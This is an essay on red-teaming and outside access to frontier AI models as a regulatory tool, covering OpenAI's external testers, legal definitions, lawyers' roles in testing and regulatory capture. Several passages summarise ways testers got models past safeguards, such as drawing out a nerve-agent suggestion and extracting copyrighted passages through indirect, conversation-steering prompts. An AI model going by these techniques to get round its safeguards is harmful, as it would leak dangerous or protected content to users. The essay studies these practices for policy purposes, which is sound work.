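# Red-teaming and outside researchers' access to frontier AI models as tools of regulation

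## What red-teaming is and how outsiders come to test AI models

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, to find its faults before others do. In AI, it mostly means using prompts, tools and tricks to get a model to give an answer or take an action that its developer wanted to prevent. OpenAI and other developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, bring in outsiders for part of this work. Statutes now single out frontier models by the computing power used to train them, their capabilities or the size of the developer, and some of those statutes require testing.

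Writers on the subject often don't distinguish red-teaming from evaluation and audit. To see the difference, suppose that a company is about to release a chatbot, and that its published safety policy promises that the chatbot will not help anyone make a chemical weapon and that a senior executive will read the test results before release.

In red-teaming, a company might hire a chemist to spend a week trying to get a dangerous recipe out of its chatbot by asking outright, asking in small pieces and posing as a novelist. The result is a list of the approaches that worked. The company might also ask the chatbot 500 fixed questions about dangerous chemistry and count the refusals. This is an evaluation, a term that covers any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including the chemist's week of red-teaming. The refusal count, unlike the chemist's list, allows a comparison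 with last year's chatbot, but the questions cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. For example, an outside firm might check whether the company followed its safety policy by reading the test records, interviewing staff and asking for proof that the executive saw the results. The company could fail the audit because the executive never looked at the results, even if the chatbot refused every question.

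In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover the whole company, including its information security and the AI systems it uses only internally. They reason that a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The practice reached computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems for weaknesses. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

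When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, with White House backing. Axios observed in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) that the term's meaning in AI had broadened to include any programme that lets users try a tool to see which prompts produce bad outputs.

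In other ways, the term's meaning has narrowed. Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly test a model that they have already built, and Majumdar and colleagues think that this misses much of the point. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues from a security perspective that people who test AI models should also examine the ordinary software around them, as experienced security teams do. The range of risks tested is also narrow. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current work favours risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulatory requirements or that have caused public controversy. This makes the term awkward to use in a statute, since some readers may take it to mean a broad critical review and others a short session of trick questions.

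### OpenAI's outside testers

The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI engaged roughly 50 academics and experts to test the model over six months, including chemists, teachers, risk analysts, security researchers and lawyers. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

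One tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent and, with the help of added tools, to find a place that could make it. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only tester from Africa, got prejudiced answers about particular groups. OpenAI used the reports to retrain the model before release, and several testers saw its answers on security become safer over the months. But 50 people working 10 to 40 hours each put in at most 2,000 hours, and Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a test that finds nothing is weak evidence about rare harms.

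*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's programme from the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and lists four aims: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and obtain an independent assessment. OpenAI begins a campaign by choosing what to test and who will test it. Its staff usually set the first priorities, because they know the model, and the outside testers then widen or sharpen them. The company next decides which version of the model the testers will see, supplies an interface and instructions, and asks for each finding in a set format, typically the prompt, the model's answer, the type of risk and a severity rating.

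The last step turns findings into fixed tests that developers can run on every later version. Outside testers of DALL-E 3, for example, found prompts that produced sexual images, pictures of self-harm and misleading pictures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like these, and could then check automatically whether the system refused or rewrote such requests.

In this account, law is a subject on which to test the model. The suggested questions are about what a model can and cannot do in legal work, whether it is overconfident, and whether it makes up citations. None of them is about whether the developer complies with the law.

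Outside testers may not be fully independent of the company whose model they test. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, and an expert with a university post does have less at stake than an employee. But the company chooses the experts, picks the version they test and decides how much to disclose. Ahmad and colleagues concede that early access gives an advantage to testers with research or business interests, and they conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company.

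This describes the programme as of November 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was among its newest models. Since then, the American executive order the account cites has been revoked, and European testing duties for the most capable models have begun to apply. Debate among specialists has also shifted from recruiting individual experts for one release towards continuous scrutiny of a whole company by organisations that specialise in it.

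### Four kinds of outside tester

What a tester can find depends heavily on what the developer lets the tester see. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any customer can. Deep access means access to non-public material, such as the model's internals, information about its training, versions without safeguards, company documents or staff. Some access falls between the two. For example, an outsider may only be able to type prompts, as a customer does, but into an unreleased version without safeguards.

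Experts hired by the developer are often in that position. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs in choosing which version to test. An early version without safeguards gives a first idea of the model's raw abilities, but it is harder to use and may understate what the finished model can do. A version with some safeguards lets experts test refusals, but it behaves differently from the product. The released product lets them examine the whole system, including account monitoring, but by then the public has it too. The experts give their results to the developer, which decides what appears in its system card, the report that accompanies a release. They may still be able to speak publicly, as the GPT-4 testers did when they talked to a newspaper a month after the launch.

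Evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models or review a developer's safety practices. They may get more access than a hired individual does, sometimes including internal documents, depending on their contract. Brundage and colleagues report that the terms of these contracts vary and are rarely made public. The developer can also influence the timing and scope of the work and what is published afterwards. Some evaluators have a publication right, a contractual power to publish findings without the developer's consent, but current agreements differ widely on this.

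Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have mostly tested models by agreement with the developer, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off. They can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. They publish some of their results but withhold details that would help an attacker or expose a company's secrets.

Other researchers test released models without the developer's permission, and the terms of service may forbid such testing. Their access is black-box unless the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download. Because they have not signed a confidentiality agreement, they can publish what they like, but the developer may close their accounts or sue them.

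Outside testers with deeper access to a model tend to have less freedom to publish what they find. Most outside assessment is done with little access and relies on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Few exercises on the same scale have followed the public one at DEF CON. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds broad support for large outside testing programmes but few attempts to run one.

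### Red-teaming in the wording of the law

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming in American federal policy as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. It described this work as done mostly by dedicated teams, which use adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, other limitations and the risks of misuse. The order also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government.

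Readers disagreed about how much this definition covered. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that the text did not require adversarial methods, so almost any organised test would qualify. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) included adversarial methods when it restated the definition. The first reading is closer to the text, where such methods are only what red teams "most often" use.

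President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, still includes the first sentence of its definition under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The entry keeps the reference to working with developers but omits the examples of harm.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses the term "adversarial testing". Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable or most widely used models, to carry out and document such testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't define it. An annex on technical documentation gives red-teaming as an example and allows the testing to be internal, external or both. Recital 114 likewise allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate,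 and calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market.

The word has since appeared, for a different purpose, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The preamble says that a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not stop legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban.

The American definition described the activity of red-teaming and covered testing for any flaw, whereas Article 55 leaves the activity undefined but limits its purpose to addressing systemic risks. Someone who checked a model for bias against job applicants was clearly red-teaming under the executive order, but would count under Article 55 only if the bias amounted to a systemic risk. The European wording has more force because it is itself a legal duty, while the American definition had effect only through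 the reporting rule and the guidelines that relied on it.

Neither wording specifies how independent or skilled the tester must be, what access the tester should have, or who may publish the results. The wording of Article 55 alone would allow a developer to use its own employees and record the results in a technical file, which the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, may ask to see. Neither text mentions researchers who test without permission. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called their absence from the American order glaring, and doubted whether existing protections for security research would cover a person who gets a chatbot to give a discriminatory answer, because that is not strictly a security matter.

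### The questions in dispute

The legal debate concerns how taking part in such tests, or advising the companies that arrange them, affects a lawyer's understanding of regulation. It also concerns who should be able to test frontier models, with what access and on what terms.

Some lawyers and legal scholars who have worked with AI developers say the work taught them things about the models and the companies that they could not have learned from documents. Critics worry that such work could lead to capture, in which regulators or experts come to serve the industry they oversee or share its outlook.

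On access there are four main views:

- Developers and evaluators should settle access between themselves by contract.
- The law should give researchers a safe harbor, a promise that nobody will sue, prosecute or cut off people who meet stated conditions. The usual condition is good-faith research: testing to find and fix faults, in a way that avoids harm and leads to responsible disclosure.
- Public authorities should have the power to demand access and to bring in outside experts.
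- Developers should have to undergo audits, perhaps by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

A person can hold several of these views at once. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want both private auditors with deep access and safe harbors for good-faith research.

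## What lawyers learn by testing models and advising developers

A legislator who wants to require adversarial testing has to decide how much testing is enough, which version of a model the developer must test, when it must repeat the tests and what it must report. The best argument for letting lawyers take part in tests and advise the companies that run them is that they find out which of these choices matter. They may learn how models fail, how companies decide what to do about a failure, and how much a test can show.

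Most of the evidence for this is testimony from participants about what they learned and from law firms about the value of a service they sell. None of them has compared rules written by people with this experience to rules written by people without it.

### Five reasons for a lawyer on the team

In the summer of 2023, Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, who teaches law at Toronto Metropolitan University, joined a group of security researchers, ethicists and engineers to try to make a large language model fail. In *Fit for Deployment?*, he does not name the model or its developer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists him among the testers of that later model. The model's false statements about a living person made him think of defamation, and what looked like pieces of training data, which the group had extracted, made him think of the right to erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data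 protection law. He writes that without a lawyer, the group might have filed both only as "problematic outputs".

Effoduh gives five reasons for including lawyers: they classify harms precisely, know privacy law, are trained in adversarial reasoning, can foresee regulation, and can compare jurisdictions. All five are about how lawyers improve testing. He doesn't address whether testing improves the law, except to say that he had as much to learn as to offer.

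Several of these reasons concern the legal meaning of a finding, which a lawyer can often work out later from a good record. A lawyer who reads the transcript of a hateful answer a month later can still say whether it would be unlawful in Germany or in the United States. A lawyer can also compare a product with a coming statute without attending the test, preferably beforehand so that the testers know what to look for. The record can also be enough for a lawyer to tell whether a leaked phone number counts as personal data, though an engineer must first establish whether the number came from the training data or the model made it up.

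Adversarial reasoning is harder to add after testing, because it affects what the tester asks next. Classifying harm can also require a lawyer to be present during testing, since one who reads only the logged failures will miss an unlawful answer that nobody recognised as a failure. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) recounts how New York City's chatbot for businesses told a user that landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance. Turning tenants away for that reason is illegal in the city. The answer contained nothing rude or dangerous, so an engineer who did not know housing law would have had no reason to log it.

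But it was a news site, The Markup, that reported this failure. The tester needed knowledge of housing law, which a briefing could have provided. Effoduh also doesn't compare lawyers with security researchers, whose job is to find weak points. *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions cross-examining models only as an idea to think about.

### A falsehood about a living person

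Effoduh's defamation example shows what a lawyer adds to testing. Suppose a tester asks a model about a real accountant with a clean record, and the model answers that a court convicted her of stealing from a charity. The tester logs the output as false and harmful and rates it severe.

A defamation lawyer would also need to know how the answer identified the accountant and who read it. In common-law countries, the accountant must broadly show that the defendant communicated a statement to a third person, that the statement identified her, and that it would lower her reputation. An accusation of theft clearly meets the last condition. Whether the answer identified her depends on whether it gave her employer or town, or only a name that hundreds of people share. If she asked about herself and nobody else read the answer, she has no claim, because it wasn't communicated to a third person.

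Fault is harder to establish. A court has to examine what the company's staff knew about such errors and what they did to prevent them, because it can't ask what a model knew or intended. How much this matters depends on the country.

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, so a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A Georgia court applied these rules to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and partly because Walters had not shown fault,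 since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.

In England, the accountant would have to show under the Defamation Act 2013 that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the statement was false. The defendant would have to prove that it was true or establish another defence. A 1996 statute protects defendants who took reasonable care, unless they were the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement. It is debatable whether a developer is the author of its chatbot's sentences.

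An American lawyer would therefore look closely at the developer's conduct, while an English lawyer would first ask who read the answer. The answer does not harm the accountant's reputation if it is read only by a tester who knows the accusation is false, but it might if a prospective employer reads it and believes it.

For the American claim, it would therefore help if the tester repeated a neutral question in fresh conversations to see how often the error recurs, noted whether a warning appeared on the screen, and reported the error to see whether the developer corrects it. The English claim requires evidence of who saw such answers in ordinary use, which a red team cannot produce. A lawyer who later sees only the prompt and the answer can identify the possible legal wrong but cannot judge how strong the claim is. With written instructions from a lawyer before the test, the tester would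 have recorded most of the missing facts.

### A copyright test at a cancer hospital

The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston ran a red-teaming exercise focused on one legal risk, that its chatbot might reproduce copyrighted text. Its staff use GPT4DFCI, an internal chatbot that runs on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft. Microsoft protects such customers against copyright claims if they test their systems and take certain precautions. Wen, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) report in *Red Teaming for Generative AI* that 42 people from hospitals, universities, companies and government spent two hours on 18 November 2024 trying to extract copyrighted text. They worked in four teams and documented 156 attempts.

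| Material | What the testers wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two famous novels | Word-for-word passages | 23% of attempts succeeded, with dedications and single sentences |
| Paywalled news articles | Full text or quotations | No attempt succeeded |
| Scientific articles | Passages or figures | No attempt succeeded |
| Clinical notes | Exact notes or private details | No exact copies; the chatbot reformatted notes in 67% of cases and refused on privacy grounds in 33% |

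Indirect requests worked best. One team got only generic text when it asked for meeting notes in the style of J.K. Rowling, but the chatbot reproduced the dedication of the first Harry Potter novel word for word when asked for it. Another team talked with the chatbot about feeling insignificant, steered the conversation towards *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and eventually got a nearly exact passage from the book.

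The hospital then added the sentence "Avoid copyright infringement" to the chatbot's standing instructions, where it has been in use since January 2025. Wen and colleagues call this a first step. They report no second round of attacks, so it is unclear how much the sentence helped.

The hospital's general counsel co-chaired the committee that authorised the exercise. The educational backgrounds listed for the teams range from bachelor's degrees to medical degrees and doctorates, but include no law degree. People with expertise in AI, security and medicine came up with the kind of indirect questioning that Effoduh presents as a lawyer's strength.

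Legal knowledge matters more for interpreting the result. The 23% is a rate of verbatim copying, not of infringement. Whether a one-sentence dedication infringes copyright depends on how much of the protected work it takes and on exceptions such as fair use in the United States. The exercise is also relevant to people who draft rules, because this chatbot reproduced some protected text even though it might well have passed a test of whether it refuses direct requests for such text.

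### Legal red teaming as a service

DLA Piper, a global law firm, sells a similar exercise under the name "legal red teaming". Blair and colleagues, who developed it at the firm, begin by listing the areas of law that apply to a product. For a shopping assistant, these include consumer protection and product liability but generally not insurance law. Lawyers then write prompts to draw out answers that could create liability. They ask the same question in different ways, as they would with a reluctant witness in a deposition. They score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and give written reasons.

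The firm then has an AI model write many more prompts like those that worked, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. Another model, trained on the lawyers' scores and reasons, rates the answers. The lawyers check a sample and revise the scoring guide where they disagree with the ratings. The client receives the riskiest answers, adds safeguards and can then repeat the test.

By June 2025 DLA Piper had tested products including a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and a company-wide assistant. Its *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reports findings that would be hard to get from outside. Clients' data scientists often said that a technical change had not affected a product's safeguards, but testing showed that the product now behaved differently. Replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, could weaken the content filter. The firm also found that business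 teams sometimes kept lawyers away until late in a project, hoping that by then nobody would stop it.

DLA Piper has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It earns fees from the testing, has an alliance with Scale AI, which provides technical red-teaming, and labels both of its papers "Attorney Advertising". Its advice to test early and regularly and to budget for it would also bring the firm more work. The papers give no failure rates and no comparison with teams without lawyers. ZwillGen, another law firm, promotes similar work by Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists, and mentions that legal privilege can cover the tests.

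The claim about changed components is still plausible, and others can check it by running the same prompts before and after a change. The claim about business teams is harder to check because the clients are anonymous.

### Noam Kolt's two roles

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was a member of OpenAI's GPT-4 red team and a research adviser to Google DeepMind during his doctorate at the University of Toronto, according to *Noam Kolt*, a biographical page from the Federmann Cyber Security Center. OpenAI thanks him in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans or policies.

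In an interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center, Kolt says he worked with DeepMind researchers on procedures for evaluating risks. He says technical projects gave him "valuable perspectives" on governing AI, but he doesn't name a particular lesson from them or from the DeepMind work. He is more specific about his own study, which tested how well a language model understood consumer contracts and found a systematic bias against consumers. Other researchers have since included his dataset in a benchmark, so they can test newer models on the same questions.

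Kolt's advisory work connects most clearly with his writing in Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, where a footnote to his name reads "Work done at Google DeepMind". The paper proposes that developers report details of training only to governments, but share test results, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers as well. For biological risks, a developer would disclose its red team's size and skills and the tools and extra training used to bring out the model's abilities, along with the results. A regulator needs these details to judge how thorough the test was.

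Kolt and colleagues also say that companies might resist reporting because they could lose trade secrets, damage their reputations, expose themselves to lawsuits or fall behind competitors that report nothing. They warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously. To address this, they propose a safe harbor that would protect the developers themselves from liability arising from what they report. Their analysis shows an understanding of how companies make decisions, but they do not say that anyone learned it inside DeepMind, and an economist could have predicted the same reaction.

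Kolt's other work shows technical knowledge that is less connected to his roles. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) argues that lawmakers should prepare for rare and catastrophic harms from AI, because new abilities and failures can appear without warning. Its evidence comes from published studies and public events, such as when Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains how AI agents plan, store information and use outside tools, and argues that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as pay, monitoring and penalties, may not work on software that acts at far greater speed and scale. The author's notes to these two articles mention neither OpenAI nor DeepMind.

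*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, recommends red-teaming to find the worst failures of legal compliance. It also calls for human experts to review models by hand, because developers have an incentive to game standard benchmarks. The survey supports these views with published research, not with anything Kolt saw at OpenAI, though a former red-teamer might well hold them.

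### Watching a company make rules

Anyone with an account can look for failures in a released model, but few outsiders can watch a company decide what to do about them. The best-known example of a legal scholar getting similar access comes from social media. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, followed the Facebook team that designed the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Her article *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws on this embedded research and hundreds of hours of interviews.

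Facebook published the Oversight Board's charter and bylaws, so outsiders could read what powers the board had. Mainly the people who were there saw which options the team dropped and which objections changed its mind. Later interviews can recover some of this, but people tend to remember the reasons for the option the team chose. Courts and regulators can obtain internal documents, usually years later and only after something has gone wrong.

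Klonick's research is stronger evidence than a general statement that working with a company was valuable, because she studied the company's decisions and published a detailed account that readers can compare with the public documents. Her research still depended on what Facebook allowed her to see, and it covered the creation of an appeals body, which is quite different from a decision to release a model despite a bad test result.

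### From experience to drafting

Specific failures are a poor basis for a statute, because developers may fix them within months. The trick that produced the Harry Potter dedication belongs in a testing manual that a regulator can revise. More general patterns are useful for longer. If replacing one component can weaken a safeguard, a law that requires testing only before release will miss failures that the developer introduces afterwards. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that systems behave differently in real use and called for a public ledger of incidents.

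Knowing how companies make decisions helps most directly with drafting laws, because a testing rule works only through what companies do in response. If Kolt and colleagues are right that disclosure discourages testing, a legislature that requires disclosure should also set a minimum amount of testing, or protect companies that report what they find.

Drafters also need to know what a test can show. Effoduh points out that testers cannot foresee every use, and that engineers cannot always turn a finding into a fix. Kaur points out that a test that finds nothing is weak evidence, which also applies to the Dana-Farber exercise because its teams had only two hours for four kinds of material. A law could therefore require developers to report the hours spent, the access given and the methods tried along with the result. Drafters can learn about these limits from a published test report without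 attending a test. Inside experience adds the most to their understanding of how a company weighed a bad result against its launch date, which such reports seldom explain.

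## Whether ties to developers bias legal scholars and officials

A lawyer who watches a company weigh a bad test result against a launch date learns something that few outsiders see. The lawyer may also come to think that the company weighed it correctly. Critics of such work argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose which outsiders to invite.
2. The people they invite want to come back, so they avoid giving offence.
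3. Confidentiality agreements stop them from revealing what would embarrass the developer.
4. So the law they write or recommend reflects the developer's view of risk.

Developers clearly choose whom to support and invite, and their choice can tilt a debate even if nobody changes their mind. A former congressional staff member interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views. Endowed professorships and seats on advisory boards are two ways to do this. But a company that wants to find faults in its models has a reason to invite people who will look hard for them. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, later called for a public ledger of AI incidents.

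The claim about dependence is weaker for a person who tests one model. Forty hours of work on GPT-4 at about $100 an hour paid about $4,000, which is not much to a salaried professor. Renewed access matters more to researchers who need unreleased models, and most legal scholars can write about liability without them. Dependence is a greater concern for long-term advisers, law firms with developers as clients, and academics who hope to work for a developer.

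Even employees, who depend on developers far more than legal scholars and officials do, sometimes speak out. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, key colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company after leaving. These cases show that ties don't guarantee silence, but we can't tell from them how common silence is, because people who keep quiet rarely make the news.

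Confidentiality does damage even if the lawyer is honest. A lawyer who knows that a developer launched a model despite a bad test result may be unable to cite it, and readers can't tell what is missing. How much is left out depends on the publication terms in the contract. Governments can also keep findings from the public. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, was ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

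The conclusion also assumes that lawmakers listen to these scholars, a premise critics often leave out. Developers have more direct ways to influence them. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026), says Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations. A company that can circulate its own bill doesn't need a law professor to write one, although a professor's support might make the bill more credible.

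### When a developer's practice becomes the legal standard

Under the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, companies help define what counts as compliance with the laws that govern them, so their habits can become law without anyone acting corruptly. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), which she wrote with colleagues, applies this theory to employee grievance procedures. American discrimination law left employers unsure what they had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted grievance procedures as the answer, employers adopted them, and courts then gave employers credit for having them.

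Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, inferring from their presence that the employer did not discriminate. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, or when the case depended on something about the organisation that judges could not observe directly.

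Red-teaming could follow the same path. A court can't easily observe whether a model is safe, but it can see that the developer hired a red team. If outside experts take part and describe the exercise as good practice in articles and before legislators, a statute or code might then refer to good practice in the industry, and a regulator who can't judge the model might accept the existence of a red team as proof of care. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this because Article 55 requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which developers do much to determine.

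Parts of this sequence have already happened. Experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. One thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would bear the same costs. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia defamation case, the judge counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors in its favour. But Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, so the judge had no other practice to compare them with. The case doesn't show that outside testers helped to set the standard.

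A practice that starts inside a company can still deserve to become law. Edelman complained that courts gave credit for a procedure without checking whether it worked. A regulator can avoid this by asking how long the testers had, what access they got and which faults the developer fixed. Experts who took part may be the first to know that an exercise was too short, and whether they help or hinder the developer then depends on whether they say so.

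### Taking on the developer's outlook

James Kwak, a law professor, used the term "cultural capture" to explain why American financial regulators were so lenient before the 2008 crisis. Regulators can come to share an industry's views without a bribe or a job offer, because people are more likely to believe those they identify with, look up to or know.

All three could affect a lawyer on a red team. The lawyer may begin to identify with the developer's safety staff. An invitation to test a secret model confers status, and the company's engineers have even higher status on technical questions. The lawyer would also find it harder to call the company reckless after working with its staff for weeks. But a tester who spends 40 hours on a model has much less contact with the developer than a bank supervisor has with bankers over a career, so the effect should be stronger on long-term advisers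 than on such testers.

Wei and colleagues found some support for the role of status. Their interviewees described company executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and promoted "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that scientists' popularity on social media may also sway regulators, but says researchers still need to find out how.

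The theory is hard to test because learning can look like capture. A lawyer who worries less about a danger after testing a model may have absorbed the company's outlook, or may have learned that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

### Interviews, news reports and funding data

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a biased article counts as capture only if it leads to such an outcome. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks, and a few with experts in Europe. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

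| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate towards certain problems and solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives |
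| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, whereas public debate has often focused on large companies using strict rules to shut out small ones. The counts measure what informed people worried about, and the list interviewees were shown may have affected their answers. The researchers excluded anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The concern about academia was mostly about research labs that need money and computers, which legal scholars usually don't need.

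Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), reach a more alarming conclusion from 100 news articles. They identify 27 mechanisms of capture, find 249 instances of them and call the situation an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Two people labelled each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. This suggests that capture is hard to recognise even with written definitions.

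Data on funding is firmer, though it covers computer scientists better than lawyers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. That measure counts both old student awards and current salaries as ties.

In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog, published a list of 329 law and policy papers on issues important to Google that it linked to Google funding. It said about two thirds did not disclose the link. Some listed scholars objected that Google had not paid for their work, and the watchdog had received money from Oracle, a rival of Google. The list shows that technology companies fund policy research, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

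### Scarce expertise and outsiders' mistakes

Defenders of participation reply that there aren't enough experts without ties. An executive at an American advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that AI resembles nuclear energy in the 1950s, with few credible leaders who are independent of industry and would not later seek a job there. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats the same shortage as a danger, because regulators who know less than the industry are easier to capture. Both points can be true, and if ties are hard to avoid, that is a reason to manage them well.

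Companies can also benefit when officials don't understand their technology. One grantmaker told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and that violations of this kind sometimes went on for ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening. Someone who had tested the advertising system might have spotted the problem sooner.

Outsiders also have interests. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, and that these groups may pressure a regulator too. A legal scholar with no link to a developer still belongs to a profession that AI may disrupt. Ball himself joined OpenAI after helping to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts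 OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

### Rules on disclosure and independence

Defenders also say that disclosure and recusal (staying out of decisions where one has a conflict) can limit bias. Legal scholarship has fairly loose rules on disclosure. Students edit most American law reviews, and each journal sets its own policy. In its statement of good practices, the Association of American Law Schools asks professors to disclose payment for their work and to acknowledge when they have argued for the same views on behalf of a client. The association offers this as guidance and does not enforce it as a disciplinary code.

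This guidance fits a paid consultant better than a red-teamer. It doesn't make clear whether a professor who earned $1,000 for testing a model in 2022 should mention it in every later article on AI regulation, or whether unpaid early access counts. Noam Kolt disclosed his work at Google DeepMind in his article on reporting by developers but not in two other articles on AI governance, and it isn't clear that the guidance required him to.

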